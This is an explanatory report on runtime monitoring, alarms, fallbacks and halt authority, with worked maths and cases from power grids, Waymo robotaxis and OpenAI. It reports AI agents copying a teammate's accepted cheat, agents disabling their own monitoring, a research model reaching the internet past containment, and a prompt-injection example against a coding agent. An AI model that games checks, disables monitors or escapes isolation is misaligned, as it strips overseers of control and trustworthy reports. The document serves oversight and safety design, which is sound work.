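Some AI systems degrade gradually. For example, Barber and colleagues proved that conformal prediction loses coverage by at most an amount proportional to the shift in the data.

Studies of attacks on language models have also found smooth curves. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models many versions of harmful requests with random changes, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals. The share of requests that got through rose steadily with the number of attempts, reaching 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10,000 attempts. Both models are now old, but developers can use the same method to plot a curve for a new one. A smooth curve is not necessarily reassuring, since an automated attacker can easily make 10,000 attempts.

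Vaid's experiments with teams of AI agents look more like a cliff edge, since cheating went from rare to almost universal once agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat. But comparing the rates with and without that cheat doesn't show how abrupt the change is. A tester would also need intermediate conditions, created by varying how prominently the record displays the cheat or how many honest solutions surround it. The result also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, whether or not it saw the cheat.

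Averages can hide cliff edges. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested image classifiers on photographs altered with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and fog, at five strengths each. A standard network labelled about 76 percent of the clean photographs correctly, but only about 39 percent of the damaged ones on average. Accuracy generally fell gradually as the damage increased. But the label for any single photograph is either right or wrong, and it flips at some particular strength. The average falls smoothly because different photographs flip at different strengths.

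A company that sorts holiday pictures can rely on the average curve, but the safety of a car approaching a stop sign depends on the cliff edge for that one sign, the point where a slightly larger disturbance changes the label. A proof that the label holds for changes up to ε does not show whether it flips just past ε or far beyond it. Testers of a system like the car's should therefore plot the worst cases alongside the average and record, for each important scene, the smallest disturbance that makes the system fail.

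## Monitoring whether the assumptions still hold

Tests before release can show what a system does once an assumption has failed, but during operation somebody also has to notice the failure. A runtime monitor is a component that checks whether an assumption still holds as the system runs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, warns that monitoring protects little if it detects a problem too late, or if the operators lack the information, time or authority to step in.

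### What to specify for each assumption

Designers can prevent some of these problems by writing down the signal for each assumption they monitor, how often that signal updates, the alarm threshold, the response and its deadline, and who decides. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| Assumption | Signal | Update | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 of any 10 consecutive sensor measurements are missing | Count of missing measurements | 10 times a second | 3 missing | Slow to walking pace within 2 seconds | Onboard software |
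| Forklifts cross a warehouse robot's route on at most 30 percent of trips | Whether a forklift crossed | After each trip | An evidence score of 100 | Return to the main corridor before the next trip | Shift supervisor |
| An AI agent under test cannot reach the internet | Outgoing connections in the network log | Every second | 1 connection | Cut the network within 5 seconds | Software stops the test, and a security engineer decides whether to restart it |

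The deadline comes from the harm. A response is fast enough only if

time until the next update + time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from violation to harm

Spain's grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, leaving almost no time for a person to decide anything. Because responding takes time, the threshold often has to be stricter than the bound. If a floodgate takes two hours to close and the water can rise half a metre an hour, the alarm has to sound at least a metre below the bound.

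*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the assumptions made for every learned component, including those about sensor quality, delays, shifts in the data and operating conditions. It also recommends that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when an assumption fails, so that the rest of the system does not treat a doubtful output as fact.

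### What a monitor can observe

Some assumptions are about things an instrument can measure directly, such as a voltage, the number of missing measurements or a network connection. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, has added an alert for power outages. Monitoring assumptions like these is mostly ordinary engineering, although the instrument can be wrong or in the wrong place.

Other assumptions, such as that a world model is accurate or that new data come from the same distribution as the old, can be checked only by comparing predictions with what happened. A single surprise proves little, because most models allow for some unlikely outcomes. The monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence, which takes time.

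Some assumptions cannot be observed in operation, such as that a guardrail's list of theories includes the true one, or that an AI model's good behaviour in tests is sincere. Designers should mark these assumptions as unmonitored and protect against their failure by other means, such as a spending cap or an expiry date. Monitoring a convenient substitute, such as the number of past incidents, can mislead, because a low count may mean only that the dangerous situation has not come up yet.

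Better instruments can sometimes help check whether a hidden assumption still holds. Nobody in New Orleans could measure the strength of the soil under the levees during the storm, but gauges on the flood walls might have shown the walls starting to tilt.

### A running test of a model's predictions

Sequential tests are a way to accumulate evidence from prediction errors. Take the warehouse robot, whose proof assumes that forklifts cross its route on 30 percent of trips. The engineers worry that the rate might rise to 45 percent. The test works as follows:

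1. The evidence score starts at 1.
2. If a forklift crosses during a trip, the monitor multiplies the score by 0.45/0.30 = 1.5.
3. If no forklift crosses, it multiplies the score by 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79.
4. If the score reaches 100, the monitor raises an alarm.

Each factor is the probability of the outcome at the feared rate divided by its probability at the assumed rate. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes this likelihood ratio as the simplest factor of its kind.

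While the assumption holds, the average factor is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.55/0.70 = 1. Whatever the score is now, its expected value after the next trip is therefore the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and this one can never be negative because all the factors are positive. Ville's inequality states that, for a non-negative martingale that starts at 1,

P(the score ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

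With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent over the entire run, however long it lasts. This is because freezing the score as soon as it reaches 100 would not change its average across runs, which cannot exceed 1. Scores are never negative, so if more than 1 percent of runs froze at 100, the average would be above 1.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one from repeating an ordinary test. An ordinary test with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each hour has a 63 percent chance of at least one in 100 hours, if the hours are independent. Ville's limit holds no matter when or why monitoring stops, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out. It also holds if forklifts cross less often than assumed, since the score then tends to fall.

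Now suppose the rate really has risen to 45 percent. The logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.45 × ln(1.5) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.70) ≈ 0.05 per trip

The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln(100), which is about 4.6, so it takes about 4.6/0.05 = 92 trips.

Researchers have adapted the method to other assumptions. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) uses it to detect changes in the distribution of incoming data, which matters for conformal prediction. *E-valuator* (2025) applies it to the verifiers that score an AI agent's work in progress.

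### Comparing the delay with the time to harm

Whether 92 trips is fast enough depends on how dangerous the extra forklifts are. If they cause one collision every 10,000 trips, the chance of a collision before the alarm is about 1 percent. If they cause one every 100 trips, the chance is about 60 percent, and the robot needs protection that works before the alarm sounds.

The delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so even a large change in the threshold has a modest effect on it. A threshold of 20 shortens the delay to about 60 trips but allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Raising the threshold from 20 to 10,000 makes a false alarm 500 times less likely, at 0.01 percent, but only about triples the delay, to about 185 trips.

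Real monitors are usually slower, because their designers don't know in advance what the violation will look like. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, show how much this matters with a simulated agent moving along a line of 13 cells. In the model, each move succeeds between 65 and 85 percent of the time. In the simulation, a wind blows to the right, so 95 percent of moves to the right succeed but only 55 percent of moves to the left. The agent tries to move left nine times in ten, and the alarm threshold is 20.

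| What the monitor uses | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true wind, known in advance | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after each move | 350 |
| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and direction | 2,100 |

The slowest monitor has to learn the wind's effect separately in every cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. The monitor that uses only the model's probabilities can miss the wind entirely. If the agent goes left and right equally often, 45 percent of moves to the left fail and 5 percent of moves to the right fail, which averages to 25 percent, the centre of the model's range. That monitor will then never gather evidence of the wind, even though its false-alarm limit is still valid, so a low false-alarm rate is not evidence that a monitor can detect anything.

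Kurečka and colleagues' design averages the scores of 300 simple tests, each for a different pattern. The average is still a valid score, and a high score on any one test raises it. In 925 trials across 23 simulated environments, the design generally detected mismatches sooner than earlier monitors. Its advantage depends on engineers choosing useful features to watch, such as the agent's position, so they still need some idea of what might go wrong.

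An engineer might also lower the threshold at the start of a run to get earlier warnings. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the threshold ever dips below the standard level, the original false-alarm limit can no longer hold for every possible score. In the "impatient" setting the paper tested, a 5 percent limit would become about 14 percent.

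Their monitor tracks a number that measures how close a system is to danger. If the proof's model is right, this number does not rise on average. The monitor multiplies the evidence score by more than 1 when the number rises and by less than 1 when it falls. An alarm means the proof has lost its statistical support, but it does not predict an accident. A system can also drift into danger without triggering an alarm if it does so no more often than the model allows. In a test on a robot controlled by a learned model, the monitor added 0.43 milliseconds to each step, and fewer runs became unsafe when an alarm triggered a preset intervention.

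Cao and colleagues restart the score with every run, so their false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. Over 1,000 runs, a 1 percent limit allows about 10 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 runs at 1 percent, the warehouse engineers would need a threshold of 100,000 in each run, which would increase the delay from 92 trips to about 230.

### Why most alarms can be false

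Many monitors do not accumulate evidence and instead give a fresh verdict every hour. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 hour out of every 1,000. A monitor detects 99 percent of the bad hours and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the good ones. In 1,000 hours we would expect

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 correct alarms, and
- 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false alarms.

Only about 9 percent of the alarms, 0.99/(0.99 + 9.99), are correct. Operators who have seen ten false alarms for every real one will probably be slow to act on the next alarm.

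Even if the monitor detected every bad hour, only about 9 percent of its alarms would still be correct. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent of good hours would raise that share to about 50 percent. Adding a second monitor, as accurate as the original and with independent errors, would raise it to about 91 percent if operators acted only when both agreed, but they would then miss about 2 percent of the bad hours instead of 1. If the same glitch can cause errors in both monitors, the second adds much less.

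The sequential test largely avoids this problem because its 1 percent limit covers the whole run, but it is slow. If the extra forklifts are present for only an hour and the robot makes 10 trips in that time, the score typically rises by a factor of about 1.6, far below 100. Detecting short violations requires a signal that someone can measure directly.

### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

All these calculations assume the monitor is running. On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected about 55 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room alarm system had not been working for almost two hours.

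The program that turned grid measurements into alarms had stalled while processing one event. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the fault to software compiled from four million lines of C code. The rest of the control system was still collecting mostly valid data, so the operators could have checked the readings by hand, but they had no reason to because a stalled alarm program looked the same on their screens as a healthy grid.

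| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it and dismiss the report |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too |
| 15:05 | A major power line touches a tree and disconnects |
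| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| Shortly after 16:10 | The blackout spreads across the region |

The three lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings when they disconnected, so a monitor that compared load with those ratings would have detected no problem. Only the third line had exceeded its lower rating for normal operation, and it did so after the first two had disconnected. The monitor would not have checked whether trees stayed clear of the lines, which was the assumption that failed. The backup server did not help because the fault moved to it along with the program. The computer staff had received automatic messages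 about the server failures but did not tell the control room, and nobody confirmed with the operators that alarms had returned after the restart.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American reliability organisation NERC, does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and instead attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. This view is useful because somebody could have decided beforehand how operators would learn that the alarms had failed. FirstEnergy's system had no alert for that.

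The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends at fixed intervals and whose absence triggers an alarm. But a heartbeat shows only that a program is running, as FirstEnergy's servers were after the restart. Engineers also need to feed in a known violation and check that the alarm reaches the person who must act on it. If a monitor stalls once in 1,000 hours on average and engineers test it daily, each stall lasts about 12 hours on average before anyone notices, so the monitor is not working about 1.2 percent of the time. That alone is more than the 1 percent of bad hours that the monitor missed in the base-rate example. Hourly tests would reduce the downtime to about 0.05 percent.

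### Monitors that learn

Engineers often lack an accurate model to monitor against and have to learn one. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on simulated runs to estimate the risk of an accident in the next few steps. In one task, an aircraft comes in to land while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor receives only noisy reports of their positions.

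Skurka and colleagues compared two monitor designs. The plain design learns a single probability for each way the situation can change. The cautious one learns a range, which stays wide where data are scarce, and reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. The researchers judged both against an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities. In a task with two robots, the plain design underestimated the risk in almost half of the test runs, mostly by a little, while the cautious one almost never did. In another task, built so that some situations were very rare, the plain design rated some high-risk runs as low-risk.

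The cautious design takes more computing time, about 20 milliseconds per estimate compared with 1.8 in one of the robot tasks. On the largest tasks, every method's estimates were far from the ideal. When the researchers hid some of the relevant variables in a task based on snakes and ladders, even the cautious design underestimated some risks. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the engineers have listed every relevant state, so the monitor can fail because of the same kind of omission it is supposed to catch.

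### Measurements that somebody has corrupted

A monitor also depends on measurements that nobody has falsified. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) analyses a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller if the network nears overload. Some of the measurements come from phones, which an attacker might own.

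Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, a monitor can stay safe against q corrupted measurement channels and avoid switching needlessly only if the remaining channels would still determine the state after any 2q were removed. For example, if one of two thermometers is wrong, nobody can tell which. With three, the wrong one is the one that disagrees with the other two. Three thermometers meet the condition for q = 1 because any one of them would be enough to determine the temperature if the other two were removed.

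The condition is easier to meet if the monitor has less to determine. In a simulated network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to determine the load in every cell, two if it only had to determine whether one particular cell was overloaded, and three if it only needed the total load. Trusted instruments help even more. Three counters that attackers could not influence raised the number of tolerable corrupted channels from two to six. A designer with a limited budget should therefore probably protect a few well-chosen measurements before adding many more that an attacker can reach.

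If too many channels are corrupt, a monitor can still keep the system safe by assuming the worst state consistent with the data. An attacker can then force a switch to the simpler controller at will, which reduces performance but not safety.

### How much confidence the evidence deserves

The monitor's accuracy was given in the base-rate calculation, but in practice engineers estimate it from past cases. An average over those cases can hide poor accuracy in the conditions where the monitor is needed most. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, examined a neural network that detects people in images from car cameras. Overall, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65 percent. Because the sample is so large, this figure looks very precise.

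Herd and colleagues then split the data by weather and time of day.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65 percent |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65 percent |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58 percent |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25 percent |

The estimate for fog adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, which gives 6/24, or 25 percent. With only 22 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 45 percent. Herd and colleagues recombined the separate estimates into a single figure, which was still 65 percent but had about 21 times as much uncertainty as the simple average.

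This method requires knowing the conditions in which each image was taken. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some clear-day cases as foggy, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. Even a few wrong labels visibly changed it because there were so few real foggy cases. Splitting the data further leaves fewer cases in each group. The data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. With only one case, the engineers should either run more tests in fog or not rely on the detector there.

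### Monitoring AI agents

The AI agent that a monitor protects can also cause a violation. Unlike a storm, it can weaken its own monitoring, and AI agents have done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The monitor, its logs and its settings should therefore be outside the agent's permissions, and somebody other than the agent should confirm that the monitor is working.

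Monitors that read a model's internal activity might help check assumptions that are hard to verify from its behaviour, such as the assumption that it acts the same way when it detects a test. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. But its interpretability team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). For now, a safety case should treat an alarm from these monitors as a reason to investigate, but should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the model is safe.

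### The objection that a guarantee needs no monitor

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of Guaranteed Safe AI, thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. Nora Ammann, who defends the proposal, describes the monitor as an extra layer that compares observations with the world model and hands control to a more conservative system if they disagree. It is consistent to want both a verifier and a monitor, because the verifier proves something about the model and the monitor gathers evidence about whether that model matches the world.

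The objection still has force against anyone who advertises the proof alone. With a monitor in place, the risk in any hour satisfies

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption fails and the monitor does not lead to a safe response in time)

Suppose a proof limits the first term, the probability of failure while the assumptions hold, to one in a billion. If an assumption fails in 1 hour per 1,000 and the monitor leads to a safe response 99 percent of the time, the second term, the probability that an assumption fails without a safe response, is 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Raising the monitor's success rate to 99.9 percent would cut the total by about a factor of ten. If nobody can observe whether an assumption holds, the total includes the full probability that it fails. The 99 percent figure also depends on the system having a safe action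 available when the monitor raises an alarm.

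## Responding when a bound is exceeded

A monitor's alarm helps only if there is something safe to do next. Operators have four broad choices: let the system continue under restrictions, switch it to a fallback (a simpler or more restricted mode), stop it, or hand control to people. Designers should choose the response in advance, because there is often no time to think once the alarm sounds, and because the event that exceeded the bound may have disabled something the response needs.

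| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with restrictions | A narrower set of conditions in which the guarantee still holds, and a way to keep the system within them | The restriction deals with the wrong condition |
| Switch to a fallback | A mode that does not rely on the broken assumption, and enough time for it to take over | The fallback fails for the same reason as the main system |
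| Stop | A state in which the system can safely remain | The stopped system blocks others, or a dangerous process carries on without it |
| Hand over to people | Enough trained people, with accurate information and time to understand it | Many systems need help at once |

A single emergency mode for every alarm is risky. In Spain and Portugal, for example, load shedding made the overvoltage worse.

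### The Simplex design

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers safely use a high-performance controller that they cannot verify, such as a neural network, by pairing it with a simple controller that they have verified. A switch lets the advanced controller run only while the simple one could still recover the system.

Call a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can bring the system to safety without breaking a safety limit on the way. The switch works as follows:

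1. At each check, it calculates every state that the advanced controller could reach before the next check.
2. If all of those states are recoverable, the advanced controller keeps control.
3. If any of them is not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, the previous check ensures that it is still in one whenever the simple controller takes over. The advanced controller can then make any mistake without causing an accident, so engineers only have to verify the simple controller and the switch.

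For example, a survey drone might fly at 15 metres per second and use 4 percent of its battery every minute. The advanced controller directs the survey, and the simple one flies the drone straight home. From 4.5 kilometres away, the flight home takes five minutes and uses 20 percent of the battery. The switch checks every 10 seconds, and between checks the drone could fly 150 metres farther from home and use about 0.7 percent. At 4.35 kilometres from home, the advanced controller may therefore continue only if at least 20.7 percent of the battery is left.

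### When the fallback relies on the broken assumption

Those figures assume still air. With a headwind of 10 metres per second, the drone's ground speed on the way home is only 5 metres per second, so the same trip takes 15 minutes and uses 60 percent of the battery. A drone that turns back with 20 percent left comes down 3 kilometres short. The switch and the simple controller both rely on the assumption about wind, so the fallback gives no protection when that assumption fails.

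The engineers could include a headwind of 10 metres per second in the calculation, but the drone would then have to turn back with 60 percent of its battery left and would do much less surveying. In a headwind of 15 metres per second, it could not get home however much battery it had. As a further fallback, the drone could land at once in the nearest clear space. This would still work in many of these cases, because it requires open ground nearby but no battery reserve for the trip home.

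Engineers can find such problems by listing every assumption and marking whether the advanced controller, the switch and the fallback each depend on it. If all three do, the design offers no protection when that assumption fails.

The same check is useful for AI agents. Suppose a coding agent reads a web page that contains malicious instructions, and an alarm prompts the operator to switch to an older, more trusted model. If the older model reads the page, it may follow the same instructions. A better fallback would also remove the page and take away the agent's permission to change files.

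Simplex is harder to apply to an agent than to a drone, because many of an agent's actions cannot be undone. No simple controller can unsend an email or make a published password secret again. One way to adapt the design is to let the agent act freely when somebody could undo the result and require approval for everything else, but this depends on people having time to give approval.

### The San Francisco outage

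Waymo's robotaxis also use people as a fallback. A car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, describes what happened to this arrangement on 20 December 2025.

A power cut that day affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. Some traffic lights were dark from about noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation surged and the answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking cars or calling them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power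 was still out.

The cars could mostly handle the dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days later, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This fallback failed because so many cars needed it at once.

Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, or about 1.9 per vehicle. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the count does not measure the fleet's effect on traffic, since it includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and routine road conditions. The commission counts a stop only if the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it cannot always tell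 whether help was necessary unless experts review the stop. These caveats are reasonable, but a car that blocks the road for 20 minutes before driving on has still disrupted traffic, and the count does not show how long the stops lasted.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account in its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. It says at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo reported only 829 vehicles in the area, so SFCTA probably counted stops as vehicles.

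At the hearing, Waymo said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials said Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. The power cut had also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun recalling some cars at about 3 pm. A single event had therefore darkened the traffic lights, overloaded the remote workers, slowed the hotline and disrupted Waymo's buildings.

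Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. It told the hearing that it had increased training for hotline staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But it declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars or say when it would increase capacity, so the city cannot work out how large an outage the new arrangements could handle.

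### How a shared fallback saturates

To see how the overload happens, suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 40 minutes of driving, and staff can answer 80 requests a minute. The fleet sends 800/40 = 20 requests a minute, a quarter of what the staff can handle, so the cars hardly wait.

Then the traffic lights go out, and each car asks after every 4 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send 200 requests a minute. The staff can answer only 80, so the queue grows until waiting cars have reduced the rate of new requests to 80. If each request takes w minutes, a car sends one every 4 + w minutes, so

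800/(4 + w) = 80

and w is 6. Each car drives for 4 minutes and then stands for 6, which means that 480 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

If N cars each drive for d minutes between requests and staff can answer c requests a minute, cars have to wait when N is greater than cd. Each wait then lasts N/c − d minutes, and N − cd cars are stopped at any time. The table applies these formulas to the same fleet, ignoring chance variation and the few seconds each answer takes.

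| Minutes of driving between requests | Requests a minute if no car waits | Wait in minutes | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 2 | 160 |
| 4 | 200 | 6 | 480 |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 640 |

Requests can quadruple before anyone waits, so an operator who watches only waiting times gets no warning. Counting requests gives an earlier signal, which is a good reason for Waymo's new alert. The queue also forms quickly. If requests arrive at random times, about 300 of the hypothetical cars have stopped after 4 minutes and about 440 after 10. In San Francisco, 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension.

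The operator could hire enough staff to answer 200 requests a minute, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car can go 10 minutes between requests, the queue disappears. The operator can also withdraw cars, since the staff can support 4 × 80 = 320 of them without a queue. Only 320 of the 800 cars are moving at any moment, so withdrawing the other 480 would not reduce the amount of driving, provided they have somewhere to park.

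In a real city, stationary cars also cause congestion, which can lead to more requests. The table is therefore probably optimistic.

Testing the fallback on one car would reveal none of this, because one car always gets a quick answer. Developers who tell AI agents to ask a person when in doubt face the same problem. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the company's safety rules. If 10,000 agents each asked one question an hour and each answer took three minutes, the developer would need 500 people answering questions at all times.

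### Narrowing the operating conditions after a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely cross. The car detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says that cars with this software might slow but not stop for such floods on faster roads, and could then lose control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Better detection alone would not have prevented this, because the car slowed down when it should have stopped.

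Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is approved to drive. It changed its maps and used weather-related controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could apply the restriction to the whole fleet at once. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

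Narrowing the domain is a good interim response because it protects people before engineers correct the fault. But it relies on a new assumption, that Waymo can predict where floods will occur. A burst water main on a dry day could flood a road that the weather controls leave open. An interim restriction should therefore have a review date, or the company may treat it as the final remedy without showing that it is good enough.

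### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access. The company's safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

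OpenAI already had a deadline for such decisions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, said that teams should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If that rule applied to this alert, the run went on for about two hours too long. A safety case that relies on detection should also state how quickly somebody will act and include evidence that they can act that quickly.

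The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, five days after the breach.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets rules for research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outside users. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the research rules, frontier models are trained without internet access while teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through the isolation. Monitoring alerts security staff and automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

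OpenAI has also built a central halt system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system runs on the same infrastructure as the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay occurs because the infrastructure temporarily stores the result of each permission check. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

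Model output also stops if the halt system itself fails. In Ohio in 2003, a stalled alarm program looked the same as a healthy grid, so operators carried on as normal. At OpenAI, a similar fault would interrupt research, so somebody would notice. The drawback is that a faulty halt system also stops harmless work, which a research laboratory can accept more easily than a hospital can.

A 35-second halt still gives ten thousand agents time to do about 97 hours of combined work. The 35 seconds also start only when somebody decides to stop. If detection takes 15 minutes and people use the full 30 minutes to decide, the halt is about 1 percent of the total delay. Faster decisions would reduce the delay much more than a faster halt, so the automatic stop for internet access is probably the more important improvement, as long as it works this time.

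### Systems with no safe stop

Stopping a research model early mostly means losing time and money. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Halting it then prevents further actions but does not reverse those already taken.

Stopping is dangerous for some systems. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed but still needed cooling. The fallback for such a system must maintain some minimum function until the exceedance ends or people have reached a safe state by another route. Its designers therefore need to specify what the fallback does and how long it can run.

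Designers can sometimes create a safe stop by changing the order of the steps in a task. Suppose an AI agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If operators halt it halfway, each database has half the records, and neither may be usable. If the agent instead copies all the records and deletes the originals only after a person has checked the copy, operators can halt it at any point before the deletion and still have a complete set.

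An organisation can also gradually lose the ability to stop an AI system safely. If a hospital uses AI to schedule operations, its staff can easily take over in the first month. A few years later, the people who knew how to do it may have left. The hospital could check whether staff can still do the scheduling by having them work without AI for a day every few months. If they can't, switching the system off is no longer a safe response, and the hospital needs another one.

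### Who has the authority to halt

A halt has a cost even when the alarm is false. If p is the probability that the alarm is correct, H the harm that a halt would prevent, and C the cost of halting, then stopping is worthwhile on average when

p × H > C

Suppose only 9 percent of alarms are correct, as with the hourly monitor in the earlier example. If a halt costs $10,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm when the alarm is real, ignoring an alarm costs $90,000 on average. The operator should halt every time, even though about ten of every eleven halts will be unnecessary.

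Unnecessary halts set back a manager with a deadline, but the harm that a halt would prevent may never affect that manager. The authority to halt should therefore belong to somebody on duty who doesn't need the manager's permission and won't be punished for a false alarm. Where harm could occur before a person has time to decide, software should have the authority to stop the system, and people should decide whether to restart it.

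At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions, 日本時事新聞 reports. The committee is further from the research teams than their managers are, but it is still part of the organisation that bears the cost of a delay.

Outsiders may also notice the harm first. In San Francisco, ambulance crews and firefighters could see which cars were in their way, but Waymo decided when to suspend the service. City officials expect the company to obey emergency geofences, digital boundaries that keep cars out of an area. These should help at the next fire, but they do little about a car already inside the boundary and waiting for an answer. First responders also need a way to reach staff who can move that car at once and who can't be tied up by a surge in ordinary requests.

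### What to show before a restart

The pressure to restart a system begins as soon as it stops, so the conditions for restarting should be written down beforehand. For example, California's utilities commission asked whether its staff should be able to reinstate some suspended robotaxi permits once the state's motor vehicle department had reinstated its own permits and the company had shown how it resolved the problem. Waymo supported this and wanted staff to have the same power over permits for driverless service, except in unusual circumstances.

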